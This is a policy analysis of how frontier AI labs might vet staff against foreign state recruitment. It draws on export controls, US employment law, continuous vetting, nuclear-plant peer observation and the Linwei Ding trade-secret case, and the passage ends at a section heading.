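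In 2026 the government briefly imposed something close to a nationality rule on an AI lab. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for all of them.

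*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the letter cited the risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. The administration said it acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. The public accounts mention no suspicion of any Anthropic employee. The company's foreign engineers seem to have lost access to the models largely because officials worried about outside users.

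Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the requirements again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Just Security, citing The Information, says that officials had earlier floated barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

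It is hard to measure how many researchers such measures drive away. Of about 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 percent were still in the United States in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace figures cited by Navy Times. The China Initiative therefore did not cause a mass departure from that group, but fewer new researchers may be coming. Among authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who had studied in China, the share still working in China rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Better jobs in China could explain much of that change, and all these figures predate the Commerce letter.

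### The case for stricter limits

People who want tougher checks argue that companies cannot currently detect the foreign ties that matter. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA before co-founding the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, said a technology company has no way to know that a new employee is "drawing a second salary from a PLA-affiliated program", meaning one linked to China's military. Prosecutors can do little about such arrangements until a theft takes place because, as he told the senators, "We only criminalize the final act."

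Lyons also argues that Chinese citizens may have little choice, since under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 they "face imprisonment if they do not cooperate" with government requests. This is a serious argument for a nationality rule, because a test of contacts can only find ties that already exist. Mei might answer every question truthfully today and still receive a demand from an official next year.

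But China's power over someone in California depends less on their passport than on whether they have relatives or property in China or plan to return. If Mei became an American citizen, her parents would be just as exposed. A colleague with a Chinese passport but no close family in China might be much harder to pressure. The questions about family and travel are therefore a more precise guide to this vulnerability than nationality is.

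Lyons wants the law to target "the system that exploits these individuals, not the individuals themselves", and he does not call for a ban on Chinese staff. He proposes that the government designate particular talent programs, consulting networks and companies as espionage organizations, and make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. His example is Lieber, who he said drew $50,000 a month from a Chinese university with military ties. Daniel would be at risk of prosecution if the Singapore firm were designated and he knew it, but Mei would not be at risk. Researchers under pressure from Beijing could report it and receive protection instead of prosecution, which might do more good for someone in Mei's position than another questionnaire.

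### What an American employer may ask

The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020) forbids employers to reject job applicants or fire workers because of their national origin. It also forbids discrimination based on citizenship status against certain groups, which the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists as citizens, U.S. nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and recent green-card holders.

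Mei is outside those groups because she holds an H-1B visa, so a lab that rejected her over her visa status might not break the citizenship rule. Rejecting her because she is Chinese would be national origin discrimination, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids.

Both laws have security exceptions. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Under Title VII, an employer may turn away someone who has not met a national-security requirement that the government imposes on the job under a statute or executive order. Both exceptions depend on a government requirement, so a lab's own fear of spies is not enough.

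Export rules do not usually give a company legal grounds to limit a job to citizens. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that these rules restrict access to technology and contain no hiring requirements. A company may need a license before it shows Mei certain files, but that does not allow it to advertise the job as open only to citizens. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that it had demanded foreign passports from green-card holders, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases Employer Guidance to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination*. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on vetting probably would not provide legal grounds either, because it only offers help to willing companies.

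A lab would therefore be safer asking everyone in a sensitive job, including Daniel, the same questions and basing its decisions on the answers. Questions about relatives in China would still most affect people who grew up there, and a rejected engineer could argue that the lab used family ties as a proxy for national origin. The lab's defense would be stronger if it could show it had also rejected Americans with unexplained foreign income.

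### Who gets to see the findings

Most leading American labs are in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate. The employer must tell the candidate the nature and scope of the investigation, get written permission, and let the candidate have a copy of the report. Lyons told the Senate that these requirements in effect prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

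His description goes too far, since the law allows the checks and only makes them hard to keep secret. Secrecy matters if the report names a suspected intelligence officer, because a guilty candidate could warn that officer. A private firm will rarely have that information. Most of its report on Mei would come from public records and her own answers, which she already knows.

Showing her the report could also expose mistakes. According to Navy Times, a congressional committee's AI-assisted report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one. A candidate could correct that kind of error in a few minutes if she saw the report.

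Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would let labs benefit from files that private investigators can't search. But if the FBI were quietly watching someone, a negative recommendation might alert that person, as a refused port credential might, and a positive one would let a suspected spy in. The FBI and GE Aviation avoided this problem by working together, but that required much more trust than a one-line recommendation.

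An unexplained recommendation would also be hard to challenge. People who lose a clearance generally receive written reasons and can appeal, but Mei would have no such right unless Congress created one. If agencies recommended against Chinese engineers far more often than others, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was evidence or nationality. The lab would still make the employment decision, and a rejected candidate could still sue it. The agencies would have nothing on file for most candidates, so the lab would have to weigh their family ties and foreign income itself.

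The other proposal is for Congress to override state law. Lyons would have Congress do this for technology companies generally. Just Security would have it override only the procedural rules, and only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, leaving other protections in place.

Neither version would be enough to keep a report secret. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act usually requires an employer that plans to reject someone because of an outside firm's report to give the person a copy first. Congress would have to change that law too, and people like Mei would lose the chance to correct errors. Congress could instead let employers withhold only the passages that a federal agency certified as sensitive. Mei could then correct a mistake about her father's old job without seeing the name of an intelligence officer who had visited him.

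## Do recurrent checks transfer to AI labs?

A foreign-influence check at hiring cannot detect an approach by a foreign government two years later. The usual remedy is a recurrent check, which the employer or government repeats after hiring, either on a schedule or whenever a record changes. Each recurrent check screens for something in particular, such as a new arrest. A lab could repeat its checks the way airports or defense contractors do, but screen for something else.

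### Watchlists, arrests and five-year reviews

TSA compared airport workers with the terrorist watchlist every time officials updated the list, according to an inspector general's summary in The Black Vault's *TSA Finds 73 Workers on the Terrorist Watchlist in 2015*. That is a large task, since TSA told GAO that American airports had about 1.8 million aviation workers in October 2019.

The inspector general's staff still found 73 workers with terrorism-related codes whom TSA had missed. Government policy barred TSA from receiving some of the terrorism-related information that other agencies held. Searching more often would not have found these workers, because their codes were not in the data TSA searched.

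Criminal records were harder to recheck. HSToday reported that FBI policy classed the vetting of airport workers as a "non-criminal justice purpose" and did not allow TSA to repeat it. TSA relied on badge holders to report their own disqualifying crimes to their airports.

The FBI's Rap Back service closes most of that gap. An agency submits a worker's fingerprints, and the FBI keeps them on file instead of searching them only once. If police later arrest the worker and submit matching prints, the FBI notifies the agency, which decides what to do. A federal notice published by Justia (2016) lists the service among the improvements to the FBI's fingerprint system. According to GAO, TSA worked with the FBI to introduce it for aviation workers. In February 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) began extending it to more employees of defense contractors.

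Nuclear plants still recheck workers on a schedule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three years for people in the most sensitive jobs.

### Continuous vetting

The government used to review clearance holders on a schedule too, every ten years for a secret clearance and every five for top secret, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Continuous vetting, which runs automated recurrent checks on people who hold clearances or sensitive posts, has largely replaced those reviews. It is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018.

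Computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person is eligible for a clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. DCSA's list of sources also includes foreign travel. When a search produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid, and investigators gather the facts before anyone suspends or revokes the clearance.

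The system already covers far more private employees than the AI labs have. DCSA's director told reporters that the agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders by December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). A DCSA official later put the number from private industry at about 948,000, according to ExecutiveGov.

Progress beyond clearance holders has been slower. By June 2026 agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the people they plan to cover, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). They had enrolled only 54 percent of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but do not affect national security, though they were supposed to have enrolled that whole group by September 2025. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations in June, with a few exceptions, and people now update their forms every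 five years.

The council, which runs the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. GAO found that the delays stem partly from a computer system that DCSA paused in early 2024 after missing several deadlines. The council does not expect clearance holders to move to the most complete version of continuous vetting until fiscal year 2028.

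The checks find information that employees have not reported. A 2019 commentary in Route Fifty, which argued for more automation, cited a Defense Department pilot in which 21.7 percent of 3,370 employees had failed to report adverse information that had arisen since their last review. For about 3 percent of the employees, or roughly 100 people, the information was serious enough that they lost their clearance.

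More recent figures suggest a steady flow of alerts. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for clearance holders, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025, counting only alerts about matters officials did not already know about. These alerts have to be resolved, and the number of cases waiting for investigators to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complain that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

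### Why the timing suits espionage and the data do not

Repeated checks make sense against foreign recruitment because much of it happens after hiring, as it did in the Google and Twitter cases. The interval between checks also matters. Linwei Ding started at Google in May 2019, so a five-year review would have fallen due in May 2024, four months after he left.

But the data are poorly suited to detecting espionage, because recruitment by a foreign state rarely leads to an arrest or a watchlist entry. Google would have learned of Ding's arrest through Rap Back only after the FBI had searched his house, and the sanctions MLex reported came even later.

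A lab with 5,000 staff would still receive about 226 alerts a year if it had the same alert rate as clearance holders. If five of those staff had been recruited by a foreign state, and were no more likely than their colleagues to be in trouble with the police or their creditors, the lab could expect an alert about one of them roughly once every four years. The alert would probably concern a debt or a drunk-driving arrest.

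Travel and financial data are more promising, but continuous vetting relies heavily on being run by the government. Clearance holders consent to searches of these records when they fill in their forms. A lab cannot ask border officials where an engineer has travelled recently.

### Signals that could accompany recruitment

A lab would therefore have to ask different questions, and keep asking them. Recruitment by a foreign state might show up as an outside job or company, unexplained money, a change in travel, or contact with foreign officials. Nobody has published figures on how often innocent lab staff would show these signs, so any estimate is a rough judgment.

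The employee and the other company both know about an outside job, and public company registers often list owners and directors. A lab may ask about outside work and forbid staff to work for a rival while it employs them. Google's employment agreement barred business activity that "directly relates" to its own, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The lab may also search public registers itself, though a Chinese register lists people in Chinese characters and many people share a name. If it pays an outside firm to investigate, the same notice and consent rules apply as for recruits. Many innocent engineers advise start-ups, invest in friends' companies or plan their own, so declared interests would be common, but a hidden post at a competitor should be much rarer.

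Banks and tax agencies hold the best evidence of unexplained money, and a lab has no right to see it. With an employee's written permission, a lab can buy a credit report, but the report mainly shows debts, not secret payments. California bars most employers from using these reports, with an exception for jobs that have access to trade secrets. Sudden wealth is also weak evidence of spying at a company whose shares have made many employees rich. An engineer who pays cash for a house, as the spy Aldrich Ames did, may have sold some stock.

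Travel is easier for a lab to check, because its own systems hold some of the evidence. Airlines and border agencies will not give a lab passenger records, but it may require staff to report trips and compare the reports with login addresses and badge records. According to the indictment, Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access from certain countries, including China. Its software was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" when someone's badge and login were in different places. Most foreign-born staff travel to see their families, so a trip alone is weak evidence of espionage. Staff probably often forget to report trips, too.

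Contact with foreign officials is the sign closest to recruitment, and the hardest to observe. The employee and the official know about it, and an intelligence agency may too. A lab may ask employees about such contact, and may monitor work accounts if it tells staff about the monitoring. It may not intercept private calls or messages, and California generally forbids employers from demanding access to personal social media, except during certain investigations of misconduct. Employees who renew a foreign passport or sell AI services to governments also deal with officials, so a lab would learn more by asking whether an official had requested internal information or offered a gift.

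A lab that treated any one of these signs as suspicious in itself would flag many innocent people. Looking for differences between what someone declared and what another record shows is more useful, but it would still produce false positives, since more than a fifth of the people in the Defense Department pilot had failed to report something.

### Ding's time at Google, month by month

The trial evidence provides one case for testing these questions. The Wire China reported that Ding began talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, almost two years before he first uploaded Google's files. The recruiter later introduced him to Rongshu, the Beijing start-up that hired him.

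Suppose Google had asked staff every January to declare all outside work, required them to report private trips abroad, and run criminal and watchlist checks continuously. The table, based on the indictment and The Wire China's account, shows when each measure could have raised a question.

| When | What Ding did | Yearly declaration | Travel check | Criminal and watchlist check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
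| August 2020 to April 2022 | Talked to a recruiter, who put him in touch with Chinese companies | Nothing to declare, since job hunting is not outside work | No known trip | Nothing |
| May 2022 | Spoke to Rongshu's head by video; uploaded 129 files | Not due | No known trip | Nothing |
| June and July 2022 | Accepted a job as Rongshu's chief technology officer; uploaded more files | Not due | No known trip | Nothing |
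| August 2022 | Discussed briefing Rongshu's staff on Google's internal library | Not due | No known trip | Nothing |
| Late October 2022 to late March 2023 | Stayed in China; met investors for Rongshu from December | January 2023: he must declare the job or lie | Possible question about a five-month stay | Nothing |
| April 2023 | Appeared before investors as Rongshu's technology chief, then resigned from it | Not due | No known trip | Nothing |
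| May 2023 | Finished the main series of uploads; applied to a start-up program as Zhisuan's chief executive | Not due | No known trip | Nothing |
| August 2023 | Joined the program | Not due | Unclear | Nothing |
| October and November 2023 | Incorporated Zhisuan, toured China and pitched to investors in Beijing | Not due | Possible question about the trip | Nothing |
| December 2023 | Uploaded more files from China while an intern scanned his badge; resigned | Not due | Badge and login in different countries | Nothing |
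| March 2024 | Faced an indictment, having left Google in January | Too late | Too late | First result |

The January 2023 declaration looks like the best opportunity. It would have come almost a year before Google discovered the main theft, but more than seven months after the theft began. By the end of July 2022, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors called trade secrets. A form every three months could have raised the question in the summer of 2022, but Ding would still have taken most of those documents.

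The date of an annual check also matters. If Google had asked in mid-May instead, Ding would have had only a job search to declare in 2022. In May 2023 he had just left Rongshu and had not yet applied to the program as head of Zhisuan, so he might have given a plausible "no" when asked about current jobs. By May 2024 he had left Google. Asking about the whole previous year, or requiring staff to report a new role within days, would avoid this problem.

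A search of public information might have exposed Ding in late 2023, although no existing screening program includes one. The start-up program published a write-up of his pitch the day after he gave it, including his name and his work at Google. Google could have found it about a month before the outside tip that exposed him.

### What is hindsight

The table includes facts that Google could not have known at the time. Ding's messages to the recruiter and to Rongshu's head were in private accounts, and the public learned of them at his trial. In January 2023 a manager would have seen, at most, a declared job at a small company in Beijing or a long trip to China, neither of which shows theft. Even with all the evidence, Chhabria, the trial judge, told prosecutors it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October, according to Courthouse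 News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

Ding also probably would not have told the truth on a form that asked whether he had another job. When a Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, asked him directly on December 8, 2023, he said no.

The number of people who would have to answer is another problem. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said that Google limited the trade secrets to staff whose work required them. If the lawyers were right, a yearly declaration from everyone with access would have meant more than 160,000 forms, many of them listing harmless side projects.

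Google could have acted on some of the missed chances without hindsight, because it already had the information. Its computers recorded Ding's uploads, and his login address should have shown that he was in China while his badge was in use in California. The Wire China reported that the company failed to flag the mismatch. Security staff testified that their software tracks six million uploads and downloads a day, and that copying text through a notes app had removed the labels the software uses to spot confidential files.

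A declaration or a travel question would mainly have helped investigators decide whose records to read. But they had a reason to read Ding's on December 8, after noticing that he had sent 66 files to a personal account. Fuller called him at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China, and found him in a dark room, looking as if he had just woken up. Fuller closed the case, and Google did not search Ding's network history until the outside tip three weeks later.

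## Does peer observation transfer to AI labs?

The intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at the door in December 2023 knew that Ding wasn't there, which Google's software had failed to flag. Peer observation collects this kind of knowledge by requiring co-workers and supervisors to notice and report worrying behavior, and training them to do it. Many companies encourage staff to speak up, but nuclear plants must train people to do so and act on what they report.

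### How a nuclear plant does it

The Code of Federal Regulations lays down the process that each plant operator must follow.

1. Training. Before they get unescorted access, workers must pass an exam on recognizing behavior that could endanger the public or national security. About once a year they take a refresher course or pass the exam again. The duty extends to the officials who run the access program.
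2. Reporting. Workers must report any concern about the "questionable behavior patterns or activities" of others. They can go to a supervisor, a designated manager or the reviewing official, who decides who gets access.
3. Passing it on. A supervisor or manager who receives a report must promptly send it to the reviewing official.
4. Review. The reviewing official reassesses the person's access, using everything the plant already knows about them. An official who has reason to doubt that the person is trustworthy or reliable must suspend or end the access while the inquiry continues.
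5. Appeal. The plant must tell a worker who loses access why, let them offer more information, and arrange an impartial review by its own management if they ask for one. The worker stays out until the review ends.

Supervisors must also review each worker once a year and interview anyone they have not seen often enough to judge. If the review is late, the plant withdraws the worker's access until the review is complete.

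This system grew out of concern for reactor safety. An older version of the rule, reproduced on the legal site Chan Robles, required supervisors and managers to watch for changes in behavior that could lead to harm if ignored. A companion rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Behavioral observation*, requires trained observers to look for signs of illegal drugs, alcohol and fatigue. According to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened access programs by order in January 2003. The Commission keeps the order's details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dealt with espionage.

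Impairment, instability and preparations for sabotage tend to be visible at the plant. A colleague can smell alcohol on a reactor operator, hear a threat, or see someone at a valve they have no reason to touch. The current rule is broad enough to let a worker report a suspected spy. But a spy does the damage elsewhere, by handing over what they know, and may seem like any other employee at work.

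### Do colleagues report what they see?

The best public evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which also keeps the database of American spies. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies and held six focus groups with 39 supervisors and employees, most of whom had top secret clearances or access to more sensitive material. Government policy already required people with clearances to report worrying behavior. The managers agreed that few did, though none of their agencies kept figures.

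The study also drew on a review of 4,721 files from clearance reinvestigations. Co-workers gave relevant information in only 1 to 3 percent of the cases where investigators questioned them, and supervisors did so in 2 to 5 percent. Low figures are partly to be expected, since most clearance holders have nothing serious to hide. But former spouses gave relevant information in 16 to 29 percent of the few cases where investigators spoke to them. Some of them may have had grudges, but they also knew more. John Walker's former wife, for example, told the FBI about his spying (Charney and Irvin, 2016, *The Psychology of Espionage*).

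People in the focus groups said they would report an obvious threat to national security. They were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or divorce, because they could not see what it had to do with spying and did not want anyone to lose a job over it. One supervisor said of alcohol and emotional problems that "for every case that is reported, 100 are not". Another had forced herself to tell an investigator that an employee should not hold a clearance. Officials dismissed her report, and the employee had a nervous breakdown soon afterward.

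People were also more likely to report serious wrongdoing in a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees that the study cites. Only 23 of them had seen someone take a bribe, but 78 percent of those 23 reported it. Of those who had seen theft of government property, 37 percent reported it. About two-fifths of the people who reported wrongdoing of any kind said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it.

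A peer observation program can fail even if every employee speaks up, because the managers who receive the reports may not pass them on. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked whether serious events that the Defense Department had already recorded elsewhere had reached the system that security officials use. Between 91 and 98 percent of positive drug tests had not, and neither had 66 to 73 percent of criminal investigations, even though someone in authority already knew about them.

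Private companies have even less evidence to go on. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 16 financial organizations and called the evidence that peer reporting is useful "slim". According to Davison's (2024) summary, the researchers found that employees want to report worrying colleagues, "but not at their own expense".

### Spies whose colleagues noticed something

Colleagues have sometimes caught spies, including Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who passed secrets to Israel in the 1980s. His supervisor had caught him lying and noticed that his work was late and he was requesting many top secret documents. The supervisor wanted to get rid of him but did not suspect espionage. Then a co-worker saw Pollard carry a package of top secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and reported it.

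Jerry Whitworth, a member of Walker's spy ring, gave his Navy colleagues just as much reason for suspicion. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, his colleagues saw him copying from a sensitive communications line without permission, noticed classified papers in his locker, and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and nobody reported him before his arrest.

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, had been working for Cuban intelligence since the mid-1980s. She memorized documents and typed up their contents at home, so nobody could see her carry anything out. In 1996 a colleague nevertheless told a security official that he suspected she was under Cuban influence, though he had only a gut feeling. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away.

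Four years later the same official learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. He remembered the interview and called the bureau, and agents arrested Montes in September 2001. Her colleague had been right, but his report was of little use until the FBI had a lead of its own, and it helped then only because the official remembered it.

Jack Teixeira's case shows that coworkers can notice suspicious behavior and still not report it. Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer technician, posted classified documents on Discord, an online chat platform. He was not working for a foreign state. From the summer of 2022 to January 2023, members of his unit on Cape Cod repeatedly saw him reading or taking notes on intelligence that he did not need for his job. According to MPR News' *Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023), some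 supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not alert the proper authorities.

The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit "intentionally failed to report the full details", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, because they feared that security officials would overreact. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* also blames inconsistent guidance on reporting and poor oversight of the night shift, but reports no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in 2024.

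The strongest warning about Pollard, Whitworth and Teixeira was how they handled secrets, not their personalities. Employees need less insight to spot a colleague with a document they shouldn't have than one with divided loyalties.

### The critical path model

Some insider-threat specialists want colleagues and managers to notice trouble much earlier. Their best-known tool is the "critical path" model, which the psychologist Eric Shaw and his co-author Laura Sellers set out in a 2015 article for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In their account, a person who turns against an employer typically moves through several stages:

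1. The person has a predisposition, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or risky associates.
2. They come under stress, perhaps from a divorce, debts or a lost promotion.
3. They behave in ways that worry others, such as quarreling with colleagues, breaking security rules or making unexplained trips.
4. The employer ignores the behavior or makes matters worse.

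Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate, but they don't claim that everyone on the path will commit one. Aldrich Ames's drinking, debts and broken rules fit the model well, as does the CIA's failure to act on them.

The model is useful in practice mainly because its fourth stage is the employer's response, which the employer controls. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said from prison that if someone had told his supervisor he was not coping, it "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while". This is a spy's own account of his motives, so it deserves some caution. But helping a troubled employee is worth doing even if they would never have spied.

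The main criticism is that the model works backward from known offenders, and nobody knows how many employees reach the third stage and do nothing worse. Charney and Irvin describe an older version by the researcher Carson Eoyang, who argued that any model based on personal traits will reject loyal people and miss some spies.

In a 2001 paper commissioned by Defense Department researchers, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued that decades of research contradict the belief that bad conduct in one part of life predicts betrayal in another. The critical path model partly addresses this objection because it accounts for circumstances and the employer's behavior as well as character.

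Testing whether peer observation transfers to AI labs would be difficult. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a report from a US national laboratory, point out that there are too few known insider cases to evaluate detection software properly. The same shortage makes it hard to test any model of how insiders behave.

A foreign service's recruit may also show no visible distress. The GE Aviation engineer who went to Nanjing was a successful specialist, Charney and Irvin class Montes as a spy who acted from ideology, and neither would have looked distressed.

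### What is different at an AI lab

Nuclear plant managers keep a list of who may enter each vital area and reapprove it at least every 31 days, so a person in the wrong place stands out. An AI lab is much more open. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, which let staff see into many projects, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story carried by NDTV. An engineer who reads widely there seems merely curious, whereas Teixeira's reading alarmed his colleagues because it had nothing to do with his job.

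OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its model weights are not in the shared repository. Peer observation is more likely to work in the smaller groups with access to those separate repositories, where people know who belongs.

Fast hiring makes changes in behavior harder to see. A supervisor who has known an engineer for three months cannot tell whether long silences and late nights are new. The nuclear rule calls for an interview in such cases, but an interviewer who barely knows the employee has little to compare the answers with.

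Frequent job changes also provide cover for espionage. Ding talked to recruiters and copied files, and an engineer about to join a rival lab might do the same. OpenAI and Apple have gone to court over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, according to Mint. A colleague who sees a large download just before a resignation cannot know whether it is espionage, theft for a competitor or someone saving their own work, but does not need to, because the lab would want to look into it in any case.

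A colleague would often see nothing suspicious. Pollard had to carry paper past other people, but Ding pasted text into a notes app, which would have looked like ordinary typing to someone at the next desk.

### What the labs teach their staff

The leading labs train their staff against spies mostly by warning them about outsiders. OpenAI has told employees that strangers might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to Mint. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transit. In one of its training stories, spies sent two women and then a young man to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

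The companies are also hiring people who could assess what employees report. According to *Help wanted* in The Straits Times, frontier AI firms have only recently begun to advertise counterintelligence jobs openly. OpenAI has been looking for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries.

This training teaches lab employees to recognize when a spy approaches them, rather than to watch their colleagues as nuclear workers are taught to do. That emphasis makes sense against state recruitment, because the person approached is usually the first at the company to know and may have nothing to hide yet. By the time colleagues notice anything, that person may already have taken money and have a reason to lie.

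Training people in what to report about colleagues could help if it is specific. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended replacing vague reporting duties with a short list of serious acts. The center's later list consists of behaviors that "require little or no speculation", according to *Personnel Security*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In another study by the center, PERSEREC (2019), experts advised training people with realistic scenarios.

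The table applies the test of speculation to things an employee at a lab might notice.

| What a colleague notices | Possible innocent explanation | How much the colleague has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A request to scan someone else's badge or use their login | A favor for someone running late | Very little, since it breaks the rules either way |
| An unfamiliar device hidden in a meeting room, as in the Alfozan case | Forgotten equipment | Very little, since security staff can examine it |
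| Training code pasted into personal notes | Convenience | Little |
| Paid advice to a foreign client nobody can identify | Ordinary consulting | Some, though the colleague can ask who pays |
| Questions about a confidential project outside the person's work | Curiosity | A lot at an open company |
| Heavy drinking or debt | A bad year | Nearly everything |
| Regular visits to family abroad | Ordinary family life | Everything |

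The best example from a real case is the badge that an intern scanned for Ding while he was away. If Google had trained its interns to refuse and report such requests, one of them could have exposed his absence. But the scanning took place in December 2023, months after he had finished his main series of uploads.

### Who gets reported

The more colleagues have to guess, the more prejudice can affect their judgment. Colleagues of Mei and Daniel, the two invented engineers from the discussion of foreign ties, hear Mei speaking Mandarin on the phone to her parents and know about her trips to Hangzhou. They also hear Daniel mention his Singapore consulting at lunch. Many would find Mei's behavior more suspicious, although the lab has far more reason to ask about Daniel's client.

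Bias in peer reports can distort a whole screening program. At a hypothetical lab, 2,000 of the 5,000 staff grew up abroad, and colleagues wrongly report 50 people a year. If they are three times as likely to report the same behavior in someone from abroad, about 33 of the reports will be about the 2,000 and 17 about the other 3,000. A security team that trusted the reports would conclude that staff from abroad were about three times as risky and might watch them more closely, which would produce more reports. Investigators in the China Initiative made a similar mistake when they treated ordinary academic ties as warning signs.

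The nuclear rule gives the worker some protection, since they learn the grounds and can answer them. But a plant may remove the informant's name from the file before the worker sees it. People are then more willing to report, but a report based on a grudge is harder to expose.

Peer observation could also silence internal critics. Disgruntlement is a recognized motive for espionage, and an employee who believes a lab is releasing a dangerous model may argue with managers, save documents and talk to outsiders. A colleague with insider-threat training could see this as the third stage of the critical path. A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who disclose catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. That channel would lose much of its value if a lab investigated people for using it.

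OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to tell a security warning from a nuisance. According to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, some staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took these to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

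OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, and that human resources had warned him over it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. He said the company had also accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, managers used a legitimate worry about prejudice to dismiss a legitimate worry about spying. The company's account would mean that he had a good point about security but broke its confidentiality rules.

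The people who told Reuters about the earlier warnings spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge how fairly they described management's response. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work and begun regular security reviews of its internal tools. One source said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

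Staff who think earlier warnings led to no action have less reason to report the next thing they see. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that security officials at least acknowledge every report and, where appropriate, tell the person who made it the outcome.

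## What would a program designed against state recruitment contain, and who would run it?

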